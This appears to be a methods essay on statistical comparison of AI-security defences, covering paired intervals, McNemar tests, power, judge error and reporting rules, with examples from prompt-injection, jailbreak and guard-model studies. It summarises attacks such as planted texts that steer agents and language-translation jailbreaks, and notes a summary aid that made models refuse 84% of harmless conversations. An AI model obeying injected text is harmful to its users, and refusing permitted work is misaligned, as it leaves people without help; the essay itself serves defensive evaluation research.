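With few test cases, a percentile bootstrap interval is too narrow. For an average over ten cases, it is typically about 18% narrower than the t-interval, the standard choice for small samples. The bootstrap resamples only the observed cases, and ten cases are unlikely to include the rare prompts that would change the result.

If A and B give the same result on all 200 prompts, every resampled difference is zero and the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. The exact method for a single rate, applied to the share of prompts on which the defences disagree, gives a more sensible answer. The true share could be as high as 1.8%, so the true difference could be anywhere between −1.8 and 1.8 points.

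Slightly more disagreement can be worse, because the output then looks normal. Suppose four prompts succeed only against A and none succeed only against B. No resampled difference can be negative, and only 1.8% of resamples omit all four prompts, so the lower end of the interval is 0.5 points. The bootstrap interval therefore excludes zero, but the exact McNemar test on the four discordant prompts gives p = 0.125. With only a few disagreements, the exact test is safer.

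Resampling the wrong unit can be a more serious mistake than either problem. To support a claim about harmful behaviours in general, the bootstrap needs to draw whole behaviours rather than individual paraphrases, as with a single rate. This is still necessary with paired data, because B may beat A on every paraphrase of a behaviour for the same reason.

### Resampling training runs as well

To compare two training methods, A and B, and not just two trained models, an analyst needs several runs of each method and a two-level bootstrap. Each draw resamples A's runs, B's runs and the test cases separately with replacement, then scores all the chosen runs on the chosen cases.

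Suppose a model trained with one method beats a model trained with another by 1.0 point on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the two models disagree on 10% of the images. The interval for the difference between these two models is 0.4 to 1.6 points. If each method also varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.39 points, as the baseline of Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues did, the interval for the difference between the methods, based on one run of each, is −0.2 to 2.2 points. This interval includes zero, so the comparison would show that one model is better but not that its method is. With the same average gain over ten runs of each method, the interval would be about 0.3 to 1.7 points.

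The two-level bootstrap cannot measure variation between runs if there is only one run, because every draw returns that run. With three runs, it understates the standard deviation between them by nearly a fifth. With more runs, it tends to overstate the variation slightly, because resampling both runs and cases counts some of the noise in individual results more than once.

Training runs can form pairs too. If two backdoor-removal methods each repair the same ten backdoored models, the analyst should resample the ten models and keep both repairs of each model together.

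### Three published comparisons

Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases, each with up to 19 planted texts aimed at the same harmful outcome. They ran all 1,433 texts on five language models, for 7,165 attacks per defence. They resampled the 90 cases, keeping every attack on a case together, and used the same 10,000 draws for every defence. If they had treated the 7,165 attacks as independent, the interval for the undefended success rate would have been 16.1% to 17.9%, less than a quarter as wide as the one they report.

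The table gives the reduction in attack success compared with no defence, and the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed. Without a defence, they completed 95.3%.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Paired reduction (points) | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 1.4 (0.6 to 2.3) | 98.7% |
| Progent (checks tool calls against a policy) | 15.4% | 1.6 (−0.6 to 4.0) | 74.9% |
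| Sandwich (repeats the user's request) | 10.4% | 6.6 (5.1 to 8.3) | 98.5% |
| ARGUS (checks the evidence for an action) | 9.8% | 7.2 (4.8 to 9.8) | 78.9% |
| DRIFT isolation (removes suspected injections) | 6.6% | 10.4 (7.8 to 13.3) | 98.0% |
| CaMeL (tracks where values came from) | 1.3% | 15.8 (12.2 to 19.6) | 13.3% |

Progent has a slightly larger measured reduction than Spotlighting, but only Spotlighting's interval excludes zero. Progent's effect varied much more between cases. With Progent, attack success fell from 14.8% to 6.4% in the office tasks but rose from 23.4% to 25.1% in the software-maintenance tasks. Showing that Spotlighting is better than Progent would require an interval for the difference between the two, which the shared draws would make easy to calculate.

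The shared draws also allow comparisons between kinds of attack. With no defence, planted text about the agent's decision rules succeeded 6.2 points more often than text that gave it a new objective (interval 2.0 to 10.4). False claims about the available actions and about the current state succeeded 4.0 and 3.6 points more often, but both intervals include zero. The paper's abstract correctly reports that all three had higher average success than attacks on the objective, but only the difference for decision rules is clearly more than noise.

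*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested defences for AI search tools that read web pages containing a planted false claim. It used 247 queries and three language models, and a judge scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how far it repeated the claim. The paired bootstrap resampled the queries 10,000 times and applied each resample to both defences. Granite Guardian, a general safety filter, reduced the average score by 1.6 points (−0.7 to 4.0), and Llama Guard 3 by 3.2 (1.4 to 4.9). The team's own detector, C-GEO Guard, reduced it by 26.5 (23.8 to 29.3).

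The published p-value for Granite Guardian is 0.096, but its interval implies a two-sided value of about 0.18, so the published one is probably one-sided. The result is not significant either way. The published intervals for the three-model averages are about as narrow as they would be if the models' results on a query were independent. However, the attack fully succeeded on all three models for about 17% of queries, compared with the roughly 3% expected from independent results. Resampling whole queries, keeping all three models' results together, would widen the intervals for the average scores and perhaps those for the reductions. Even in the worst case, Llama Guard 3's interval would stay just above zero, and C-GEO Guard's lead would hardly change.

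Zheng and colleagues also report that with one of the models, Llama-4, Granite Guardian made the outcome worse on 74 queries and better on 57, and they call the filter an amplifier. McNemar's test on those 131 queries gives a p-value of about 0.16, so chance could easily explain the imbalance.

C-GEO Guard's narrow interval applies only to new queries attacked in the same way. The same language model wrote the attack pages for both training and testing the detector, using the same template. On pages from an independently written template, the reduction for one model was 16.2 points, compared with 26.5 in the main test. A bootstrap over queries also can't show how much of a defence's lead comes from its data budget.

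A third study, *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), adds a permutation test. Language models read fraudulent conversations of up to four rounds and decided after each message whether to refuse. A refusal in the first round scores 1 and a refusal in the fourth scores 0.25. With a structured summary of the links between senders, organisations and requests, the average score rose from 0.847 to 0.978, a paired difference of 0.131 with a bootstrap interval of 0.066 to 0.206.

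The permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. If the summary had no effect, each pair's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The program therefore flips the signs of these differences at random 10,000 times and counts how often their average is at least as far from zero as the measured average. This gave p = 0.0004. For yes-or-no results, the procedure amounts to McNemar's test. The share of conversations in which a model complied with the fraudster fell from 7.5% (six of 80 pairs) to zero. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.031 for this change, and the published permutation value is 0.032.

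The 80 pairs come from two models, two random splits of the data and 20 test cases per split, so there are at most 40 distinct cases. If both models always responded to the summary in the same way, the interval for the score would widen to about 0.03 to 0.23, which still excludes zero. The compliance result is more fragile because its six pairs could come from as few as three distinct cases, and a three-to-nothing split gives p = 0.25. With the summary, the models also refused 84% of harmless multi-round conversations, up from 36%.

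### When each defence faces its own attack

An adaptive attacker writes different prompts for different defences, so the evaluator can no longer pair results by prompt but can still pair them by behaviour. For each defence, a behaviour's result is 1 if the attacker found a prompt that worked and 0 otherwise. The formulas stay the same, but the claim is now about how each defence performs against an attacker with a particular method and amount of effort.

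Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how well this kind of pairing works. They ran an automated attack on 100 behaviours against the language model Vicuna-7B, once without safeguards and once with each of seven safeguards, and repeated everything three times with different random seeds. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of behaviours. Two runs against the unprotected model had an average correlation of only 0.62, so they disagreed on about 15 behaviours in 100.

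Pairing by behaviour therefore helps, but only partly. With one run on 100 behaviours, the paired interval for the difference between two equally good defences at this level would typically be about ±7.5 points, compared with ±12 unpaired. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the correlation between runs averaged 0.30, so pairing would narrow the interval by only about 17%. Repeating the attack and averaging the results for each behaviour reduces the run-to-run noise.

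One of the seven safeguards, the perturbation aggregator, makes several slightly altered copies of a prompt and answers according to the majority of the responses. When attempts are paired by behaviour and repetition, 43 succeeded only without the aggregator and 15 only with it (exact McNemar test, p = 0.0003). The aggregator lowered the success rate by 9.3 percentage points, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.2 if the 300 pairs are independent. But the pairs come from 100 behaviours with three repetitions each, and if the three repetitions always agreed, the interval would be about 0.9 to 17.8.

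Alotaibi and Ahmed also paired by prompt, running the same prompts with and without the aggregator. The aggregator reduced attack success from 76% to 54% on prompts from the search against unprotected Vicuna, and from 74% to 60% on prompts from the search against the aggregator itself. They note that both reductions, 22 and 14 points, exceed the 9 points from pairing by behaviour. However, the same-prompt results come from a single repetition, in which the reduction paired by behaviour was 16 points. Much of the apparent discrepancy is therefore variation between repetitions.

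On Llama-2, the choice of pairing changes the conclusion. When results are paired by behaviour, the aggregator seems to raise the attack success rate from 15% to 50%. Pairing by prompt gives smaller differences. On prompts from the search against the unprotected model, the rates are 17% with the aggregator and 15% without it. On prompts from the search against the aggregator, they are 53% and 42%, with 23 behaviours where the attack succeeded only with the aggregator and 12 where it succeeded only without it (p = 0.09). Most of the 35-point gap therefore arose because the search against the aggregator found stronger prompts, many of which also worked on the unprotected model.

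Neither kind of pairing is enough alone. Prompts found against one defence make the other look stronger than it is, while separate searches may come closer to one defence's real weakness than to the other's. It is better to try every prompt on both defences and count a behaviour as breached if any prompt works, as robust accuracy does for images. On Llama-2, this would raise the unprotected model's breach rate from 15% to at least 42%.

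The same rule can combine different attacks. A guard model, which classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, let through 3% of attempts in the main attack on Vicuna but 19% in a second attack with a thirtieth of the search effort. If a success by either attack counts, 21% of attempts got past the guard, 69% got past the aggregator, and 76% succeeded with no safeguard. The guard is still far ahead, but its lead is smaller than in the main attack alone.

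An inconsistent judge can also create disagreements between identical defences. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same response to their automated judge twice, it changed its verdict 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the judge alone would produce about nine discordant results on 200 prompts, compared with the 28 in the running example. They therefore took the majority of five verdicts on each distinct response and reused that majority verdict wherever the same text appeared.

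### The top two CIFAR-10 models

The two leading models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard score 73.71% and 73.10%, a gap of 0.61 points. If the scores came from separate samples of 10,000 images, the confidence interval for that gap would be −0.61 to 1.83 points. This would include zero, so sampling noise alone could explain the gap.

Both scores come from the same 10,000 images, though, with each model facing its own altered version of every image. An analyst can therefore pair by image. Using the formula for the paired standard error, the interval excludes zero only if

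1.96 × √( (q − 0.0061²) / 10,000 ) < 0.0061

which requires q to be below 0.097. The models would have to disagree on fewer than about 970 images. If their failures were unrelated, they would disagree on about 3,900. The second model is the first one's network with an added operation called MeanSparse, so they probably fail on many of the same images and could well be under the limit. The leaderboard lists only the totals, which aren't enough to check.

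The choice of attack matters more than the pairing here. Under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, the first model scores 73.71% and the second 75.28%, which reverses their order. The second model's 73.10% comes from a further attack adapted to its added operation. On the AutoAttack scores alone, the second model leads by 1.57 points, and even the unpaired interval, about 0.4 to 2.8, excludes zero. A sound statistical analysis of those scores would have ranked the second model first. Resampling the images could not have exposed the mistake, because every result in the sample came from AutoAttack, which was too weak for the second model.

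## From an interval to a claim of improvement

In the 200-prompt example, the paired 95% interval for defence B's gain over A runs from 0.9 to 11.1 points. The interval excludes zero, which is good evidence that B is better on prompts like these. But the true gain could easily be 2 points, so the evidence that B is much better is weak.

### Four claims and their margins

An interval can support four claims. Three of them need a margin, the smallest difference that matters in practice. The table uses a margin of 3 points. Its last three columns compare a defence with no defence, using intervals from the studies by Zhang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues.

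| Claim | Requirement | B against A (0.9 to 11.1) | Spotlighting (0.6 to 2.3) | Granite Guardian (−0.7 to 4.0) | DRIFT isolation (7.8 to 13.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some improvement | Lower end above 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Useful improvement | Lower end above 3 | No | No | No | Yes |
| No worse (non-inferiority) | Lower end above −3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equivalence | Both ends between −3 and 3 | No | Yes | No | No |

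Spotlighting gives a real improvement over no defence, but one too small to matter in practice. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, describes this kind of result as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

The word "superior" can hide such a result. *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims* (Ganju and Rom, 2017) points out that a new drug can be called superior when its advantage is smaller than the margin, even though the old drug is then non-inferior to it by the same margin. The paper therefore separates statistical from clinical superiority. A paper on defences could similarly use "lower attack success" for any gain above zero and keep "useful improvement" for gains above the margin.

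A non-inferiority claim suits a defence whose main advantage is something other than better performance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that many engineering papers claim the same performance at a lower cost, and advises them to declare a margin in advance. Otherwise, a team that gets an interval of −0.7 to 4.0 can choose a margin of 5 points after seeing the result and claim equivalence.

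Another option is to report the smallest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what language models can report about themselves. For a measured gain Δ̂, this margin is |Δ̂| + 1.645 × SE, which is about 3.6 points for Granite Guardian and 10.3 for B. Readers can compare it with the margin that matters to them.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

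An interval that includes zero usually includes other values too. Granite Guardian may have had no effect, or it may have reduced the score by 4 points. A small test can make almost any two defences look equal.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memory, is unusually open about its low statistical power. It ran each condition 40 times and calculates that its test would detect a difference between two defences with attack success rates of 0% and 10% only 21% of the time. The paper therefore advises readers to interpret its null results for partial reductions conservatively.

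The best evidence on how people use the word "equivalent" comes from compressed language models, which developers shrink to make them cheaper to run. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that compression had left a model's performance essentially unchanged. None stated a margin in advance. Singh also compared 1,707 pairs of results, each from one compressed model and its original on one task. In 69% of the pairs for older models and 78% for newer ones, the results were neither significantly different nor demonstrably within 2 points of each other.

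Models with equal scores can also behave differently. In 145 of Singh's pairs the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Two defences with a 14% attack success rate may likewise fail on different prompts. A company that swaps one for the other would then be open to attacks that used to fail, even though the success rate was the same.

### How many prompts a claim needs

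Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. For paired yes-or-no results, it depends on the gain Δ, the number of prompts n and the share q on which the defences disagree. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive it for a one-sided test. For an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, their reasoning gives

power ≈ Φ( Δ × √(n/q) − 1.96 )

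where Φ converts a normal score to a probability. For 80% power, the expression in brackets has to equal 0.84, so

n = q × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

With q = 0.14, detecting a 6-point gain takes about 300 prompts, and detecting a 3-point gain takes about 1,200. These counts are for independent prompts, so a test set with many paraphrases needs more.

With 200 prompts, the test had a 62% chance of detecting a true 6-point gain and a 20% chance of detecting a 3-point one. Low power also exaggerates the gains that reach significance. At this sample size, a measured gain has to exceed about 5 points to be significant, so if the true gain is 3 points, every significant result in B's favour overstates it by at least 2.

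Showing that two defences are equivalent within a given margin takes more prompts than detecting a gain of that size. Singh gives 962 prompts for a margin of 3 points and 2,164 for 2 points, again with 14% disagreement, and says these give 80% power. They give 60%, because an equivalence test can fail at either end of the interval and the formula allows for only one. Reaching 80% power takes about 1,330 and 3,000 prompts. Singh's figures do give 80% power for a one-sided claim that a defence is no worse.

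Detecting a reduction in rare failures requires much larger tests. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, give only 22.6% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and that 80% power requires 4,670 prompts for each system in a two-sided test. Those figures assume that each system is tested on a separate sample of prompts. Testing both systems on the same prompts reduces the number needed, but it is still about 1,600 even if every prompt that defeats the better defence also defeats the worse one.

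Prompts that have the same outcome against both defences add nothing to a paired test, so Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping examples on which the two systems are unlikely to differ. They cut one benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the useful examples. An evaluator of defences could drop prompts that have never succeeded against any system, but would have to choose them using earlier tests of other defences. The remaining prompts will exaggerate the gain in percentage points, so this method is suitable for testing which defence is better but not for measuring by how much.

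### Several baselines at once

Suppose the team compares B with five older defences, and the smallest of the five p-values is the 0.036 from the running example. If B were no better than any of them and the tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of at least one p-value below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be at most 0.01. The p-value of 0.036 is above this threshold, and the matching 99% interval for the gain, −0.7 to 12.7 points, includes zero. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* shows that the exact McNemar test is somewhat cautious. The less cautious "mid-p" version counts only half the probability of the observed result, but its p-value of 0.024 is still above 0.01.

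Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never supports fewer claims. For five comparisons, the analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it instead controls the average share of false claims among all claims made. The analyst finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/5, and accepts every comparison up to that rank. Here are invented p-values for another new defence and five baselines.

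| Baseline | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| D | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| E | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| F | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| G | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni supports a claim of improvement over C only, Holm over C and D, and Benjamini-Hochberg over all but G. Holm is the better choice for a typical results table, because readers may rely on any single row. Benjamini-Hochberg suits screening dozens of detectors, where a few false leads do little harm.

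Some claims need no correction for multiple comparisons. If the team claims that B beats all five baselines, all five tests must succeed, so testing each at the ordinary 5% level is strict enough. A team also needs no correction for a single main comparison that it named before seeing any results.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (August 2026), Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Uncorrected tests on the six pairs of models produced at least one false claim in 19% of simulations. The rate would have been 26% if the tests were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in three pairs. A Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4%.

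Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without a correction, and three did with either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. One of those three was borderline, since a second reasonable analysis gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the limit of 0.0033.

The paper recommends first testing whether the models differ at all, and comparing pairs only if they do. That first step is less useful for defences because most tables include an undefended model or a very weak baseline, so the overall test will nearly always find a difference. Only the corrected pairwise comparisons can then show which defences differ from each other.

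A correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison the team ran, including those left out of the paper. Chandrahas reanalysed a published table of nine language models, which gives 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, although their uncorrected p-values were about 0.02 to 0.03. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests, and paired tests might have confirmed more of the gaps.

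Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power, but a team can plan for this. Detecting B's 6-point gain at the 1% level takes about 450 prompts instead of 300. With very few cases, a correction can make significance almost impossible to reach. *SkillShield* (2026) compares its defence for coding agents with five baselines at a corrected level of 0.01. One set of tests used eight malware families. With eight pairs, the smallest p-value that an exact version of its test can produce is 0.0078, and the next smallest is 0.0156, which is above the threshold. A comparison could therefore pass only if SkillShield did better on all eight families, and 31 of the 60 comparisons met this condition. The other 29 may include real improvements that eight families are too few to confirm.

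### Protection and harm to normal use

A defence that improves protection can also make a model less useful for ordinary tasks. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which tests a jailbreak defence on 33 models, therefore reports safety and usefulness together. It notes that Llama Guard does best on safety but reduces usefulness.

For detectors, an overall score is a poor substitute for a comparison at the same false-positive rate. Shire and Kim trained two detectors that scored almost the same, 0.9985 and 0.9979, on a measure covering all thresholds. On a measure restricted to false-positive rates below 10%, the second detector was well ahead, with 0.937 against 0.850. Low false-positive rates matter most in practice because attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is an attack, only 7% of the first detector's alarms at its chosen threshold would be genuine.

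The rates being compared also have to refer to the same unit. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that splits a document into overlapping windows and flags the document if any window looks suspicious. For a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, a false-positive rate of 1% per window becomes 98% per document.

Matching detectors by false-positive rate is imprecise when the sample of harmless queries is small. *PVDetector* (2026) sets thresholds for its own detector and its baselines to flag at most 1% of 100 harmless queries. If a threshold sits just above the second-highest of 100 scores, the true false-positive rate has a 90% chance of being between about 0.4% and 4.7%. Two detectors "matched at 1%" could therefore have true rates that differ tenfold, and a confidence interval for attack success at those fixed thresholds would not include this uncertainty.

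An example in the software package *pROC* uses a medical score to show how the interval depends on whether the threshold or the false-positive rate is fixed. The 95% interval for the share of cases detected is 26.0% to 54.0% at a fixed threshold, and 32.8% to 68.8% at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%. Someone already using a detector at a known threshold needs the first interval, while a paper that ranks detectors at a stated false-positive rate needs the second, which the paired bootstrap can provide.

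Many defences cannot be matched on clean accuracy. A robustly trained classifier may have no setting that makes its clean accuracy equal to a rival's. The paper then needs a joint confidence interval, a pair of ranges that contain the true differences in both clean and robust accuracy with 95% confidence. The simplest method is to calculate each range at 97.5% confidence, so that the chance of either missing the true difference is at most 5%.

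Suppose the team also sends A and B 1,000 harmless prompts. A wrongly refuses 10 and B refuses 16, with 5 refused by both. The joint interval is then:

- attack success falls by 0.1 to 11.9 points
- wrongful refusals change by between −0.3 and 1.5 points

On a graph of one difference against the other, these ranges form a rectangle. *Statistical inference for diagnostic test accuracy studies with multiple comparisons* extends the idea to several medical tests at once, with one pair of ranges for each. In this example, the team can claim that B blocks more attacks and is no worse on refusals if the margin is 2 points, but not if it is 1 point.

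Safety and wrongful refusals need the same statistical treatment. Otherwise a team could test attacks on thousands of prompts and refusals on fifty, then report a significant safety gain and no significant increase in wrongful refusals. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of guards for models that read images, avoids this by running the same 20 paired comparisons on both measures, with the same correction. Screening the input a second time after recovering hidden text gave eight significant safety gains and eight significant changes in refusals. The other component it tested gave no significant safety gains, and most of its changes in refusals weren't significant either.

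### When the judge is wrong

A judge that is less accurate on one defence than on the other can reverse their order. If it counts a share h of real successes and a share f of failures as successes, the true attack success rate is

α = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

Suppose the model answers bluntly under defence A, so the judge has h = 0.90 and f = 0.05. Defence B makes the model hedge, and the judge often misclassifies harmful answers as refusals when they are hedged, so h = 0.60 and f = 0.02.

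| | Measured rate | h | f | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 17.6% |
| B | 14% | 0.60 | 0.02 | 20.7% |

B looks 6 points better but is actually 3 points worse. Using 20,000 prompts instead of 200 would narrow the interval for B's apparent gain to 5.5–6.5 points, which would make the false gain look more certain.

Such differences do occur. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook one model's safe answers for harmful ones but rarely did so with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the rate itself, using answers that people have also labelled. The correction adds uncertainty. If the team estimated B's h from 50 labelled successes and its f from 100 labelled failures, the standard error of B's rate would rise from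 2.5 points to about 5.3.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the judging procedure can change a ranking of attacks. The researchers ran eight attacks on three models, using 50 harmful requests. When they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, attacks that translated the requests into less common languages ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate. When a language model scored the answers for specific and convincing help, the same attacks ranked last, with 2.7%. Many of the apparent successes were useless. In 31 of the 50 answers the researchers inspected from one model, the model had merely translated the request back into English.

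If the 150 results are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are 91.5% to 98.2% and 1.0% to 6.7%, both narrow and both describing the same attacks. The study reordered attacks and did not compare defences, but the same mistake could affect a defence that makes a model ramble or change the subject.

Judge errors accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed answers as successes, and an attacker gets 50 tries at each request, the judge will report a breach on 39.5% of requests even if every try fails. This penalises strong defences most, because an attack on a weak one often succeeds early and stops. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that, in its example, adjusting for false positives moved one repeated-sampling attack from the highest success rate to the lowest.

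### When the attack is too weak

A confidence interval for robust accuracy on 10,000 images extends about one percentage point on either side of the estimate, but a better attack can lower the score by far more. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences and reduced the accuracy of some to that of an undefended model. They did so even though the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Later work has found similar failures in other defences, including some for language models.

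Kaur's framework helps explain why a failed attack can be such poor evidence. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of weak defences and 10% of strong ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against a strong defence as against a weak one. If it succeeds against only 5% of weak defences and 1% of strong ones, failure is just 1.04 times as likely against a strong defence, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from it. To estimate these rates, an evaluator needs a positive control, which here means running the attack on a defence already known to be breakable. If the attack can't break that defence, its failure against a new one shouldn't count in the new defence's favour.

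### Does an average matter against a determined attacker?

Critics of this approach can object that attackers search for a prompt that works rather than drawing prompts at random from a benchmark. Of the 200 prompts in the running example, 40 defeat A and 28 defeat B. An attacker who can try all 200 and needs only one success will beat both defences, so the 6-point gain doesn't help against that attacker.

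Kaur makes a related argument about the test set. Harmful behaviour might occur only on prompts that attackers almost always use but the benchmark almost never includes. In that case, a benchmark with no successful attacks limits the failure rate on prompts like its own, but not the rate attackers would achieve. Limiting that rate requires an assumption about how the benchmark's prompts relate to the attackers' prompts.

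A good evaluation includes a search for the worst case. Measuring robust accuracy involves such a search, and so does a test that counts a behaviour as breached if any prompt works. In these evaluations, only the images or behaviours are a random sample, so the confidence interval describes how the result would vary across other samples of them under the same method of attack.

Chance also affects whether an attacker succeeds. Kaur treats an adaptive campaign as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. An evaluator can repeat the whole campaign with different people or random seeds and calculate an interval for how often it succeeds. This interval is usually wide; if five independent campaigns all fail, the exact 95% interval for the success rate still extends to 52%.

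Statistical theory can also address the worst case when the attacker's options are defined. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on a model's risk under a specified set of adversarial actions. The bounds converge as the amount of data grows, but they do not cover actions outside the set.

Averages matter when attempts are limited or expensive. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about five on average to succeed against A and seven against B. This difference is a real benefit if the system blocks an account after three suspicious requests, but hardly any if attempts are free and unlimited.

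The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that a defence is secure, since no interval over a benchmark can support that claim when the attacker may do something nobody sampled. It doesn't succeed against the narrower claim that B resists a stated kind of attacker better than A does. Someone who makes that claim still has to rule out chance. Appealing to the worst case doesn't remove that requirement, because a gain too small to distinguish from noise under known attacks is no evidence of an advantage under unknown ones.

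## What reporting checklists ask for and what a full report contains

Specialist advice about attacks, conference checklists and security venues' rules on sharing code and data all help researchers decide what to report in a defence paper. None of the main examples requires a confidence interval for the difference between a new defence and its baseline.

### Existing rules

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 advice on evaluating defences includes a checklist of 25 main items, nearly all of which concern the attack. Authors should state a precise threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities), run adaptive attacks, and release their code and trained model. They should also confirm that accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the attacker is allowed to change an image drastically, because otherwise the attack is probably faulty.

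The 2019 paper replaced an earlier list by one of its authors, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018). Carlini objected to comparing a new defence's score against fixed attacks with an older defence's score against adaptive attacks, and called this the most common comparison in the literature. The 2019 paper says authors should report an older defence's accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has since run on it.

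Carlini and colleagues give only two warnings about data. Authors shouldn't test a defence solely with the attack they used to train it, and they shouldn't train a general-purpose defence on the rotations and noise meant to test it. The checklist has no item on how much data a defence used, whether the baseline had the same, or confidence intervals. Carlini and colleagues do recommend scoring each example by the most successful attack on that example, instead of averaging each attack over the whole test set. Anyone with such records for two defences can easily compute a paired confidence interval.

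NeurIPS (2021), a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a paper checklist that borrowed from earlier lists on reproducibility and dataset documentation. The 2026 version has 16 questions. Authors answer each one with yes, no or not applicable, and justify the answer in a sentence or two. The organisers reject papers without the checklist and publish the answers with accepted papers.

Several of the questions bear on comparisons. Authors have to specify "data splits, hyperparameters, how they were chosen", and under the guidelines they should provide scripts that reproduce the baselines as well as the new method. They should also disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, which gives a rough idea of how much tuning they did. For error bars, they should state which "factors of variability" are covered, how the bars were calculated, and whether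 they show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. If one attack in 100 succeeds, for example, the normal interval runs from −1.0% to 3.0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%.

An author could truthfully answer yes to all these questions without revealing that the baseline had a tenth of the data, that some training examples reappear in the test set, or that the difference between the methods is within the noise. NeurIPS also accepts "no" on error bars if they would take too much computation. That is a fair reason for not repeating a large training run, but authors can compute a confidence interval over test cases from the results they already have. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to what a comparison needs, because it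 tells researchers who compare models or tools to use inferential statistics and not rely on summary figures alone.

Security conferences focus on access to materials. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for its 2027 security symposium, requires an "Open Science" appendix in every submission. In it, authors must describe the code, datasets and models needed to evaluate their main contributions, and explain anything they can't share. They have three days after the deadline to upload these materials and may not change them afterwards. ACM CCS requires a similar appendix.

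USENIX also requires a threat model for papers on machine learning security. Neither the call nor this guidance mentions tuning data, overlap with the test set or statistical uncertainty. A determined reader might reconstruct much of a data budget from the released files, and could calculate a paired confidence interval if the files include the result for every test case. But authors can satisfy the rules without releasing enough information to do either.

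### How often papers comply

Confidence intervals were uncommon before these rules. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018) found that 32% of the machine-learning papers it reviewed gave confidence intervals, and only 3% formally tested a new algorithm against a baseline. None of the papers with intervals cited or derived the formula. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks and found that statistical testing was still rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites their figure of 16% for papers with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The 2018 and 2025 reviews covered different kinds of paper, so the percentages don't show a decline.

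In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined 72 papers on language models from leading security and software-engineering conferences. They judged that data leakage, mostly possible overlap between training and test data, was present or likely in 47 papers, only ten of which discussed it. In 27 of the 47, the evidence was indirect, such as a test set that had been online before the model's training cutoff. To measure the possible effect, they added 20% of the test data to a model's training set, which raised its F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11.

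They also found that 53 of the 72 papers did not identify the exact model version, and none acknowledged the problem. In their own test, attacks designed to extract a secret key succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against another. If a paper tested its baseline on the first version and its new defence on the second, an 11-point difference could come from the model alone.

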